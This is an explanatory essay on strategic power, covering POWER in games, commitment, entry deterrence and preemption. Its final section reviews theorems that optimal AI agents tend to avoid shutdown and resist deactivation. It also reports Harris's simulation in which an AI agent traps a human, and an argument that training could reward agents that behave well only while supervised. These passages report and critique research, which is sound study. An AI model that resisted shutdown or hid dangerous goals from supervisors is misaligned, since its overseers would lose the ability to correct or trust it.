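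If the players' rewards always add up to a constant c, their POWER adds up to at least c. It equals c only when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, where each is already playing as well as possible against the others. This is because a player's POWER is never less than their average reward, and those average rewards add up to c. If any player could do better by changing strategy, that player's POWER is higher than their average reward, so the total is above c.

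Suppose two players each show a coin. Ann gets 1 if the coins match, and Bob gets 1 if they don't. If both always show heads, Ann gets 1, and Bob could get 1 by switching to tails, so their POWER adds up to 2. If both toss their coins fairly, neither could average more than one half by playing differently, so the total is 1. Two chess beginners are like the players who always show heads, because each makes mistakes that a perfect opponent could use to win.

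Even in a game where only one side can win, both players can have a lot of power if both play badly. As they improve, each loses the ability to profit from the other's mistakes, and one player can gain POWER only if the other loses it. Turner had expected the total to be constant throughout. A commenter on the post found the theorem rather obvious, since better play by one side leaves the other with fewer good options, and this criticism seems fair.

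Stavrianos also suspected that each player has the maximum possible POWER when all players have identical rewards, but that can't be true for every set of strategies. Suppose two people get 1 each if they both go to the better of two restaurants, a half each if they both go to the worse one, and nothing if they go to different ones. If both plan to go to the worse one, neither can get more than a half by changing plans alone. Identical rewards are therefore enough for maximum POWER only if the players can also coordinate.

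Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, simulated two agents with unrelated goals moving around a maze of 31 cells. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The human agent first learns the best way to behave for each of many random reward functions, while the AI agent moves at random. The AI agent then learns while the human agent's behaviour stays fixed. Harris then calculated each agent's POWER for all 961 pairs of positions.

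The human had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and the AI stood in a dead end. Across all positions, the two agents' POWERs were negatively correlated, even though their goals were unrelated. Harris calls this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". When the agents always had identical rewards, their POWERs matched perfectly.

This seems to conflict with the middle row of the table, where it makes no difference how many options someone with unrelated interests has. A footnote in Harris's report helps explain why. Each agent gets a separate random reward for every pair of positions, so whenever the AI moves, all the human's rewards change. The human also learned its behaviour alongside an AI that moved at random, and never adjusts. An AI with more places to go can probably disrupt the human's plans more. If the agents cared only about their own positions and could pass through each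 other in the maze, neither would have a reason to care where the other was.

Harris then stopped the agents from occupying the same cell. When the agents gave little weight to future rewards, this made the correlation between their POWERs less negative, because both did better when they weren't next to each other. When they gave future rewards more weight, the correlation became more negative. The AI's POWER was now highest when the AI was close enough to trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human's POWER was much lower in those positions. This pattern appeared fairly abruptly as Harris raised the discount factor. The AI's reward also depends on where the human is in this experiment, so trapping the human gives the AI more control over that reward, as well as keeping the human out of its way. Harris presents these results as existence proofs from a few examples, and notes that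 early tests with a different starting behaviour for the AI changed the results fairly strongly.

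## A firm that gains by giving up an option

One firm supplies all the cement in a town, and a rival is deciding whether to build a plant there. If the rival comes, the established firm, which economists call the incumbent, can accommodate it by sharing the market at a decent price. Or it can fight, by cutting prices until both do badly. Suppose the payoffs are:

| | Incumbent gets | Rival gets |
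|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 5 | 0 |
| Rival enters and incumbent accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| Rival enters and incumbent fights | 1 | −1 |

Once the rival has entered, the incumbent does better to accommodate. The rival can work this out in advance, so it enters, and the incumbent gets 2. If the rival instead sees the incumbent make it impossible for itself to accommodate, the rival would lose 1 by entering, so it stays out and the incumbent gets 5. The incumbent gains 3 by giving up the option to accommodate, so it should be willing to pay up to 3 to do so.

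The larger-set argument still holds for any fixed choice by the rival. After entry, an incumbent with both options gets 2 and one that can only fight gets 1, and without entry both get 5. But the rival enters if the incumbent has both options and stays out if it can only fight, and the inequality applies only when the rival's choice is the same in both cases. The diner who avoided hamburgers also gained from a smaller menu, but she was protecting herself from temptation. The incumbent would choose the better option for itself after entry, and the rival enters because it expects this.

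### Binding oneself

A party makes a commitment when it deliberately gives up one of its own options, usually to change what others do. The economist Thomas Schelling put commitment at the centre of his theory of bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book on game theory rather than the book itself.

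His main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to him, so announcing a limit of $16,000 won't convince her. Instead, he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $17,000 would then leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house, and if she sells, the buyer doesn't forfeit anything.

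A penalty would also be enough for the cement firm. If it had to pay a fine of more than 1 for accommodating the rival, it would prefer to fight, so the rival would stay out and the firm would never have to pay the fine.

The commitment works only if the rival sees it. If the rival overlooks it and enters, the incumbent has to fight and gets 1 instead of 2. Suppose the rival notices the commitment with probability v, and otherwise assumes that the incumbent will accommodate. The incumbent then gets 5v + (1 − v) = 1 + 4v on average, which is more than 2 only if v is above one quarter.

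The commitment must also be hard to undo. The background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize that Schelling shared gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his troops, which shows the enemy that they won't retreat. The house buyer's bet is easier to undo, because the seller can offer the third person a small sum to cancel it. If the third person refuses, the seller can threaten to sell for $16,000, which would leave that person with nothing. Schelling suggests betting with many people at once, so that the seller would find it too expensive to negotiate with all of them. Union leaders can commit themselves in a similar way before wage talks. If they want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60, they can persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2. The employer then knows that they can't accept $1.60 without losing their own positions.

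The commitment also has to come before the other side moves. If the rival has already built its plant and can't get the money back, an incumbent that gives up the option to accommodate only lowers its own payoff from 2 to 1. So Schelling says the best defence against a threat is to act before anyone can make it. People can also protect themselves by having less power to give in. At Yale, where he taught, instructors couldn't change a course grade once it was on record, so students had nothing to gain by pressuring them.

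Real commitments are seldom absolute, and Schelling says that often neither side knows exactly how strong they are. A doubtful commitment may still be enough to deter entry. If the rival thinks the incumbent will fight with probability p, it expects to gain 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p from entering, so it stays out when p is above two thirds.

A commitment can also win cooperation. Schelling notes that textbooks list the right to be sued, which sounds like a burden, among the legal privileges of corporations. A company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money, because lenders wouldn't believe its promises. The option to cheat without consequences is worth giving up if others will then do business with you.

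### When both sides commit

A defender of the larger-set argument could reply that the ability to commit is itself an option, so the incumbent that kept its rival out did gain from having more options. This is true when only the incumbent can commit, but it may not be when both firms can.

Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When two people bargain face to face, whoever says them first wins. But if they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding demand before the other's arrives. If the buyer has sworn to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to take no less than $19,000, there is no sale, even though both would have been glad to make a deal.

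Suppose two people can divide 10 between them if they agree. Each must decide whether to commit to taking 9 without knowing what the other has done. If neither commits, they take 5 each. If only one commits, the other accepts the remaining 1, which is better than nothing. If both commit, neither gets anything.

Committing is the better choice if the other person won't, and the worse one if they will. One stable outcome is that one of them commits and the other gives way, but nothing in the game determines who does which. If they behave alike, each must commit with some probability q that leaves the other indifferent:

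9(1 − q) = q + 5(1 − q), so q = 4/5.

There is then a 64 percent chance that both firms commit and get nothing. Each firm averages 1.8, about a third of the 5 it would get if neither had the extra option of committing.

### Known to be listening

Schelling points out that when two people exchange letters, someone who can't receive messages may have an advantage, provided the other person knows it. They can't learn of the other person's demand in time to give way to it, so the other person has to hold back.

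A small market shows the same effect with a definite answer. Ann and Bob sell strawberries, and the price of a crate in dollars is 12 minus the total number of crates they bring. Ann can pick 4 crates or 6, and Bob can pick 3 or 4. Picking costs nothing, and they sell every crate they pick.

| | Bob picks 3 | Bob picks 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann picks 4 | Ann earns 20, Bob 15 | Ann earns 16, Bob 16 |
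| Ann picks 6 | Ann earns 18, Bob 9 | Ann earns 12, Bob 8 |

If Bob has to choose without seeing Ann's crates, Ann picks 4, which earns her more than picking 6 would, whatever Bob does. Bob can predict this, so he also picks 4, and each earns 16. Suppose instead that Bob can count Ann's crates before he picks, and Ann knows it. She picks 6. Bob's best reply is to pick 3, which earns him 9, whereas picking 4 would earn him 8. Ann earns 18. Bob earns 7 less than he did without the information because Ann knows he will see her crates.

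The information itself does Bob no harm. If he counted Ann's crates without her knowing, she would pick 4 and he would still earn 16. Good's theorem doesn't apply here because the number of crates depends on whether Ann expects Bob to look.

Bob would therefore pay someone to put up a high fence between the two fields. Schelling gives grimmer examples, such as a kidnapper who can't expect a ransom if he can't reach the victim's family. But the family has to be out of reach before the kidnapper acts. Schelling says it does no good to be out of town when the messenger arrives if the other side has already committed itself to the threat.

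### Building too large a plant

A cement company usually can't swear an oath never to share a market, but it can build more capacity than it needs, as the economist Michael Spence proposed in 1977. If a rival entered, the company could run at full output, and the price would fall so far that the rival lost money. The extra capacity could stand idle as long as the rival stayed away.

Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (published as an article in 1980), studied how an incumbent's earlier decisions affect what a rival expects to happen if it enters. Spare capacity deters entry only if the incumbent would gain by using it once the rival had arrived. If the incumbent would earn more by leaving the capacity idle and sharing the market, the rival has no reason to fear it.

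The entry game can show when that is so. Suppose the incumbent needs extra plant in order to fight, and that the payoff of 1 for fighting already includes the plant's cost, k. If the incumbent builds the plant before the rival decides, it can't recover k. Not counting that spending, the incumbent gets 1 + k from fighting after entry and 2 from accommodating, so it will fight only if k is more than 1. Keeping the rival out leaves it with 5 − k, which is better than 2 only if k is less than 3.

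So a plant that costs 2 keeps the rival out and leaves the incumbent with 3. If the plant costs only 0.5, the incumbent would still accommodate, so the rival enters and the incumbent gets 1.5, less than if it had built nothing. If the incumbent could resell the plant after deciding to accommodate, only the part of the cost it couldn't recover would count toward the 1. Irreversibility is the incumbent's reason to build, whereas in the valley it was a reason to delay building.

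The new plant is worth building because it removes the incumbent's reason to hold back after a rival enters. It also gives the incumbent the means to produce more, so an outsider who saw only the plant might conclude that the incumbent was gathering resources or preparing for a rise in demand.

In Dixit's main model, the incumbent never builds capacity that it would leave idle, but under other assumptions it may. In *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, Allen, Deneckere and colleagues (2000) model an incumbent and a rival that choose their capacities in turn and then compete on price. They find that the incumbent may hold idle capacity when it keeps the rival out.

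*Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (Lieberman, 1987) examined investment in 38 chemical product industries and found that incumbents rarely built excess capacity to deter entry. Incumbents and entrants generally invested in similar ways. Studies of other industries have sometimes found firms using idle capacity against entrants, so the evidence is mixed. It is also hard to collect, because a rival that stays away leaves no record, and a plant built to discourage rivals can look just like one built for a growing market.

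Incumbents' behavior after entry looks more like the theory. In *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (1987), Lieberman found that in industries with only a few large producers, incumbents invested faster after a newcomer arrived but slowed their investment to make room when another incumbent expanded. He found no such difference in less concentrated industries. The incumbents in concentrated industries apparently responded aggressively to newcomers even though they had rarely built capacity beforehand to keep them out. Perhaps fighting was more profitable for them than it is in the table, in which case they didn't need to commit to it. But whatever response the newcomers expected, it didn't stop them from entering.

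### Making a rival's options worse

The incumbent can also gain by restricting its rival's options instead of its own. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) describe how a large firm can profit by making production more expensive for its competitors. It might lobby for a product standard that it already meets, sign exclusive contracts with retailers, or start an advertising race that smaller firms have to match at greater expense. They also cite an analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement that hurt small producers, which relied heavily on labour, more than large ones, which had more machinery.

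*Exclusion and Antitrust* gives a direct example. In 1914 the aluminium company Alcoa allegedly signed contracts that paid electric utilities to withhold power from rival producers, though Alcoa bought no electricity from these utilities itself.

Salop and Scheffman's model has one large firm and many small ones. The small firms take the market price as given and produce until another unit would cost more than it sells for. The large firm serves the remaining buyers. When the small firms' costs rise, they produce less at any given price, so the large firm can sell the same amount as before at a higher price. Raising the small firms' costs is profitable for the large firm if that price rises by more than its average cost.

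Suppose buyers want 100 − 2p units at price p, the small firms supply 3p units, and the large firm's cost is 4 a unit. The large firm does best at a price of 12, where it sells 40 units for a profit of 320. Then a new regulation adds 5 to the small firms' unit cost and 1 to the large firm's. If the large firm still sells 40 units, the price rises to 15 and its profit to 400. It can do slightly better by selling 45 units at 14, for a profit of 405. At that price, the small firms sell 27 units instead of 36, and buyers pay 2 more per unit than before the regulation.

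The size of the gain depends on how easily buyers can go without. With straight-line supply and demand as in the example, if the small firms supply s more units for each dollar on the price, and buyers want d fewer, the price at which the large firm can sell its old output rises by

(rise in the small firms' unit cost) × s/(s + d).

Here that is 5 × 3/5 = 3, so the large firm would welcome any regulation that cost it less than 3 a unit. If all buyers left at the slightest price increase, d would be infinite, and the large firm would gain nothing by hurting its competitors.

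In the chess experiment, White gained by limiting Black's moves because Black wanted White to lose. The small firms aren't trying to make the large firm lose, and the large firm doesn't seek their losses for their own sake. It gains because they sell to the same buyers. The small firms don't always lose, either. Salop and Scheffman show that when the industry has barriers to entry and buyers can't easily go without the product, a rise in everyone's costs can raise the price so much that profits increase across the whole industry.

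Salop and Scheffman think such strategies are more credible than driving a competitor out by selling at a loss. A large firm loses more in a price war than a small one because it sells more units at a loss, and it gains only if the competitor eventually leaves. Raising the competitor's costs can be profitable at once, even if the competitor stays. The cement firm had to bind itself because fighting would later have been against its interest, but a firm that profits immediately from carrying out its threat doesn't need to.

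### Waiting when someone else can build first

Competition can also make waiting less valuable. For the widget factory in the valley section, building at once was worth $600, and waiting a year for news of the price was worth $773. Those figures assume that nobody else can build. Suppose instead that there is a probability h that a rival takes the whole market during the year and leaves the firm nothing. Waiting is then worth $773 × (1 − h), because the news helps the firm only if the market is still available. The firm should build at once if h is above about 22 percent.

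The rival is making the same calculation, so h isn't a fixed number. Suppose two companies can each adopt a new machine that gets cheaper every year. Going first is worth 2 in year 1, 4 in year 2, 6 in year 3 and 7 in year 4, while going second is always worth 4. A company with no rival would wait until year 4. But if one company plans to adopt in year 4, the other would rather adopt just before it and get nearly 7 instead of 4. The first company should then plan to adopt even earlier, and so on back to year 2, when going first is worth the same as going second and both companies end up with 4.

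Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, prove that with two firms the threat of pre-emption makes the leader's and the follower's gains equal. The result doesn't generally extend to three or more firms. They also show that if a firm gains little enough by adopting first, both firms may adopt late, which is the best they can do if they act alike.

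Competition reduces the value of waiting, and how much depends a good deal on how firms can respond to each other. In a 2002 model by Steven Grenadier, competition removes most of that value, and firms invest when the expected profit is barely above zero. Each firm in the model sticks to a plan that takes no account of what the others actually do. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, show that these plans are not stable once firms can react, because any firm could invest a little sooner and take over the others' opportunities to grow. They find an equilibrium in which the option to delay is worth nothing, and every firm invests whenever expected returns cover the cost, as though it had to decide now or never.

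That conclusion doesn't carry over to every competitive market. Novy-Marx (2007), in *An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, finds that waiting keeps significant value when competing firms differ from one another, and that these firms pass up some investments that would be profitable on average. In *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, two rivals can each invest several times in a growing market. If demand is volatile enough, or the market's average growth rate is close to the risk-free interest rate, the only equilibrium is for both to invest together, at the date best for society.

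Firms can end up waiting for each other instead of racing to enter if the second firm learns from the first one's mistakes or pays less to enter. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, give the second firm a lower cost and find that both firms then delay entry for much longer, each hoping that the other will go first. In some conditions each firm enters only with a certain probability, which can fall as demand rises.

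## A maze with a shutdown state: the theorems on power-seeking

Someone trying to predict what a future AI system will do may know nothing about its goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what such an observer could still predict from the layout of the agent's world. It proves that in many layouts, most of the goals an agent could have would lead it to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. Most later theorems about power-seeking build on this result.

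### The maze

Turner and colleagues describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process. This is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and the agent's action.

A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number for each step it spends there. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount factor γ. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy gives the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

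Their main example is a small maze with eight states. The agent starts at a fork, where it can go left, go right or shut down. Each side has an entrance that leads to a room with two cells, and the agent can move between the two cells. In the right room it can also stay in either cell indefinitely. In the left room it can stay in the lower cell, but from the upper cell it has to return to the lower one at the next step. It can never go back to the fork.

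If the agent shuts down, it stays in that state forever and keeps receiving that state's reward. An agent whose reward function assigns a high enough reward to shutdown will therefore choose it.

### Measuring power

The formula for POWER, the measure that Stavrianos later extended to games, is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function, and V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent with an optimal policy for R would get starting from state s. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The fraction in front turns a total over infinitely many future steps into an average per step.

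Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. After shutdown, the agent gets the same reward at every step, and that reward is 1/2 on average. From either cell of the right room, it can pick the better of two cells and stay there, where the reward averages 2/3.

The lower left cell takes a little more work. Call its reward a and the upper cell's reward b. At the next step the agent can be in whichever cell is better, which is worth max(a, b). At the step after that it gets a, either because it stayed put or because it had to come back from the upper cell. This two-step pattern repeats forever, so the discounted average is (max(a, b) + γa)/(1 + γ). Averaging over the random rewards gives

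POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

| Position | γ near 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Lower left cell | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Either right cell | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

An agent that hardly cares about the future loses almost nothing by being in the left room, because it can reach either cell at the next step. A patient agent loses more because it can't stay in the upper cell.

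These figures depend on how the rewards are distributed. If an observer knew that the agent was rewarded only for shutdown, the same formula would give shutdown the most POWER of any state. To say that the right room has more power in general, Turner and colleagues needed a way to compare rooms without choosing one distribution.

### Counting the ways to shuffle rewards

They did this by taking a reward function and listing every way to shuffle its numbers among the states, a list they call the function's orbit. "Right is better than left for most reward functions" then means that in every orbit, right is strictly better at least as often as left is, so "most" can include an even split.

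Suppose one state is worth 3, another 2 and the other six nothing. There are 56 ways to place these numbers in the maze. For an agent that wants the highest average reward in the long run, going right is best in 22 arrangements, going left in 17 and shutting down in 11. In the remaining 6, both numbers fall on the fork or the entrances, which the agent only passes through, so its choice makes no difference.

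Whatever the reward values are, at least as many arrangements of them favour right as favour left. Suppose an arrangement favours left, and the rewards of the left entrance and cells are swapped with those of their counterparts on the right. Everything the agent could do on the left is now possible on the right for the same rewards, and the left offers at most what the right used to offer, so the new arrangement favours right. The swap pairs each arrangement that favours left with its own arrangement that favours right.

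Right comes out ahead because some arrangements favour it both before and after the swap. If the upper left cell is worth 3 and the upper right cell is worth 2, the agent can average only 1.5 on the left, so it goes right. After the swap, it has even more reason to go right. If one state is worth 1 and all the others are worth nothing, two arrangements favour each room, so the count is tied.

The general option-keeping result has the same proof. Suppose that what the agent can do after action A includes a relabelled copy of everything it can do after action B, and that it can reach the states that follow only by taking one of these two actions. Then for every discount factor, A is optimal for most reward functions, in the sense just defined. If the agent can't return to its starting state after B, A also tends to give it at least as much POWER as B does. Turner and colleagues suggest that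 most agents in a room with a vase would therefore not break it straight away, since breaking it only removes possibilities.

This result differs from the larger-set argument because of the relabelling. The right room contains a copy of the left room rather than the left room itself, so an agent that wants to be in the lower left cell is worse off going right.

### Avoiding shutdown

The option-keeping result doesn't cover shutdown in this maze. The shutdown state starts giving reward immediately, while an agent heading for a cell must first spend a step at the entrance, so neither room contains an exact copy of shutting down. A simple counterexample contradicts Thorstad's summary, which states that left beats shutdown for most reward functions at every discount factor. Suppose one state has reward 0 and the other seven have reward 1. If γ is between 0 and 1, shutdown is best or tied for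 best in 7 of the 8 arrangements, all except the one where the shutdown state has the 0. Left is best or tied for best in only 6, because a 0 at the left entrance or in the lower left cell makes it worse.

Turner and colleagues get their shutdown result by letting γ go to 1, so that only the long-run average reward matters. That average depends on where the agent ends up, not on what it passes on the way. They prove that for most reward functions, an optimal agent won't end up in any particular state if there is another it could stay in instead. If there are at least three such states, ties alone can't account for the result. A robot might still pause in the middle of a room on its way somewhere else. But an agent that enters the shutdown state can never leave, so it can end up elsewhere only by avoiding shutdown entirely.

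If the maze's rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, an agent that cares about average reward does best by going right in 47 percent of draws, going left in 29 percent and shutting down in 24 percent.

Turner and colleagues also apply the result to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Going left leads straight into a ghost and a "game over" screen, while other directions leave thousands of possible endings within reach. They keep the game's rules but vary the reward function, so the agent may not care about the score. Under most reward functions, the agent still does better by not going left, because its favourite ending is probably one of the thousands.

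From this they conclude that agents maximizing average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. They also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, though the maze contains no resources or other agents.

### Where the theorems stop

The theorems cover worlds with finitely many states, in which the agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to still hold. The option-keeping result requires symmetries that they describe as hard to satisfy. The shutdown result applies more widely, but irregular randomness in the environment can make its conditions hard to meet too. They say that they haven't proved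 that superintelligent agents will seek power.

An optimal agent may pass up POWER. In one small world, moving north gives the agent a POWER of 3/4 and moving north-east gives it 2/3, but north is the better move for only a third of reward functions.

Three rooms in a one-way row give the same figures. Suppose the agent can enter the row at the first room or the second, and can then stay in any room or move on to the next. Its discount factor is close to 1, and the rewards are independent and uniform. From the first room it can reach the best of three rooms, whose reward averages 3/4, while from the second it can reach only the best of two. But it should enter the first room only if that room is the best of the three, because otherwise it would waste a step there. An agent that had yet to learn which room was best would start at the first one, but these agents already know, so two thirds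 of them skip the first room even though it is the position with the most power.

POWER can also be misleading for agents with limited knowledge. There is some policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the optimal policy in the formula with the best policy the agent knows about, so that the agent's power grows as it learns.

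### Agents that don't optimize

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any decision-making procedure with adjustable settings, such as a reward function. A procedure is retargetable from outcome set A to outcome set B if, whenever its settings lead it to choose A, shuffling those settings can make it choose B instead. If n different shuffles always do this and never produce the same settings twice, then within every orbit at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

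In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Agent that picks the highest | Agent that picks the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | Cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Ghost |
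| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Ghost |

An agent that picks the best outcome avoids the ghost in four cases out of six, and so does one that picks the worst. The theorem covers both, since it applies to any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes. The second agent avoids the ghost because two of the three outcomes lie in the other direction, not because survival helps it get what it values. In this respect the result is closer to the neighbour betting on the street with nine shops than to Bostrom's thesis about what helps an agent achieve its goals.

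Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects treasure and avoids traps. The player begins with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If the reward function values actions, an agent that takes the highest-valued action will do something other than climb down about four times out of five. But if every other action would kill the player, an agent whose reward function values final outcomes would tend to climb down, because more outcomes are possible if the player survives. An observer therefore has to know whether the agent values actions or outcomes before using these counts to predict what it will do.

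For agents that learn by trial and error, the tendency to seek power depends on ability. An early learning program called DQN never learned to leave the first room of the game, so no change of reward could make it leave. A program that can explore three more rooms might find a sword as well as the key in the first room. If it stays in the first room because the key earns more reward, swapping the two rewards will send it after the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that more capable training methods would be easier to retarget in this way, and would therefore produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

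That seems plausible, but designers who can retarget an agent can also give it a harmless goal. The theorem is about how many of the possible settings lead to power-seeking, and it doesn't predict which one designers will pick. Turner and Tadepalli accept that the result isn't worrying if the agent shares human interests, and doesn't apply if the agent can't be retargeted.

### Goals that survive training

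Training rules out many goals, so a trained agent's goals aren't a random selection from all possible reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the training-compatible goal set, which is their term for the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal.

In a game called CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. That training fit two possible goals, getting the coin and reaching the end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

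Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the trained agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. From there it can't reach any of the states it saw in training, so its training doesn't depend on the rewards of the states it can reach. Shuffling those rewards turns one training-compatible goal into another.

In this model the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, but it can return repeatedly to some of the other states. If a goal favours shutdown even though the discounted number of visits to such a state is more than 1, the shutdown reward must be larger than that state's reward. Swapping the two rewards produces a goal that favours carrying on, because the agent can then collect the larger reward repeatedly. If there are n states like this, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that favour carrying on. Therefore, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that favour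 one or the other favour carrying on, which is at least 90 percent when there are nine such states.

The number of such states depends on the discount factor. At 0.5, a state where the agent can stay indefinitely counts only if it is one step away. At 0.9, it can be up to 22 steps away and still count.

Krakovna and Kramar make several simplifying assumptions: the agent learns a goal, training picks it at random from the training-compatible set, the world is finite, rewards are never negative, the discount factor is high, and the agent can't reach any familiar state. Ruling out negative rewards matters because an agent that would get a negative reward in every remaining state would have reason to shut down. The random choice of goal may matter even more. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but that goal was simple and carried over from training to the new levels in an orderly way, rather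 than giving each unfamiliar state a random value.

### From possible goals to an actual agent

Thorstad accepts the original theorems but argues that they support much less than people have taken from them. Arguments for catastrophe depend on the strongest of the three claims about power, and avoiding shutdown falls well short of that claim. Evidence that an agent would resist shutdown matters most once there is some reason to think the agent is already pursuing something dangerous. An agent can also gain POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, by getting into a better position to do something good, such as saving the whales.

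He then proposes replacing the maze's shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the option-keeping result implies that most reward functions favour going there at least as much as going left or right.

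Ten dream states are enough to reverse the earlier figures. With independent uniform rewards and an agent that cares about average reward, shutdown is the best choice 24 percent of the time and dreamland is the best choice the other 76 percent.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive answers. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger by giving agents a Dreamland to go to. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much the same and value them about equally. He has considerable sympathy for the second answer. But if ten similar states should count as roughly one, shutdown being a single state in the model doesn't show that agents will avoid it.

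A defender could fairly point out that Dreamland needs electricity, so a real machine that wanted to stay there would have reason to protect the supply. But the theorem doesn't include that need unless someone builds it into the model. As Tarsney notes, results that depend on substantial assumptions about the environment give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

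Thorstad's other main objection is that shuffling an agent's values doesn't show what the agent will do, because it acts on the values it has. Suppose an agent in the original maze values shutdown at 3, each left cell at 2, each right cell at 1 and everything else at 0, which is (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1) in the order he uses. This agent will shut itself down, even though most of the 1,680 ways to arrange those numbers don't favour shutdown. If the agent cares about average reward, going right is the only best choice in 681 arrangements, going left in 417 and shutting down in 321, with ties in the other 261.

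The count could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with different values. Thorstad replies with the example of meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives many more ways to reassign the values among the options, and some crime comes out best in three quarters of them. That doesn't make him lucky to be law-abiding, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. He thinks a highly capable agent with reasonable training data and even an imperfect ability to learn values would similarly come to prefer shutting down to doing grievous harm.

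His example shows that having many bad options doesn't make a bad choice likely. Defenders of the theorems could still reasonably dispute that training an AI system resembles raising a person, which the example doesn't establish. Turner and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They write that their counts describe what to expect without prior information, and that designers do try to specify good reward functions, though it may be hard to choose one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

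Krakovna and Kramar's paper is one attempt to close the gap, but it has to assume that training picks at random among the goals that fit. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues instead that training could reinforce dangerous goals. A system with such goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalize anything else. This would earn it high rewards in training, which would strengthen the dangerous goals that led it to behave well. If this is right, dangerous agents would not arise only by chance. But the argument depends on a claim about how training works, not on counting permutations.

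### Turner's change of mind

In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) took the theorems to suggest that because most agent goals conflict with human ones, an agent "would very probably resist correction". He estimated that, unless the field changed course, there was about a 70 percent chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

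Two years later, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) called his two papers on power-seeking irrelevant counting arguments and said he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems. One of his reasons is that a reward function doesn't necessarily describe the trained system's goals. In common training methods, the reward controls how strongly each experience changes the system, and a system changed this way needn't pursue reward. A theorem about agents that maximize a given reward function may therefore provide little information about the agents produced by training with that function.

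His other reason applies to counting in general. He quotes the example of a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems. Almost every function that fits those problems gets nearly all other sums wrong, because a function can give any answer to a problem outside the training set. Someone counting functions would therefore expect the network to fail on new problems, but in practice networks do learn to add. Training strongly favours some of the functions that fit, so the proportion of possible functions with some property is a poor guide to whether the trained network will have it.

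*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* mainly concerns language models that get most of their ability from predicting text, followed by light training on human feedback. Several commenters objected that this leaves out the systems most likely to be dangerous. Programs such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, plan by searching for moves that lead to high reward, although Turner disputes that reward is their ultimate aim. Another commenter pointed out that developers had already gone beyond light feedback by using reinforcement learning to train models' chains of reasoning.

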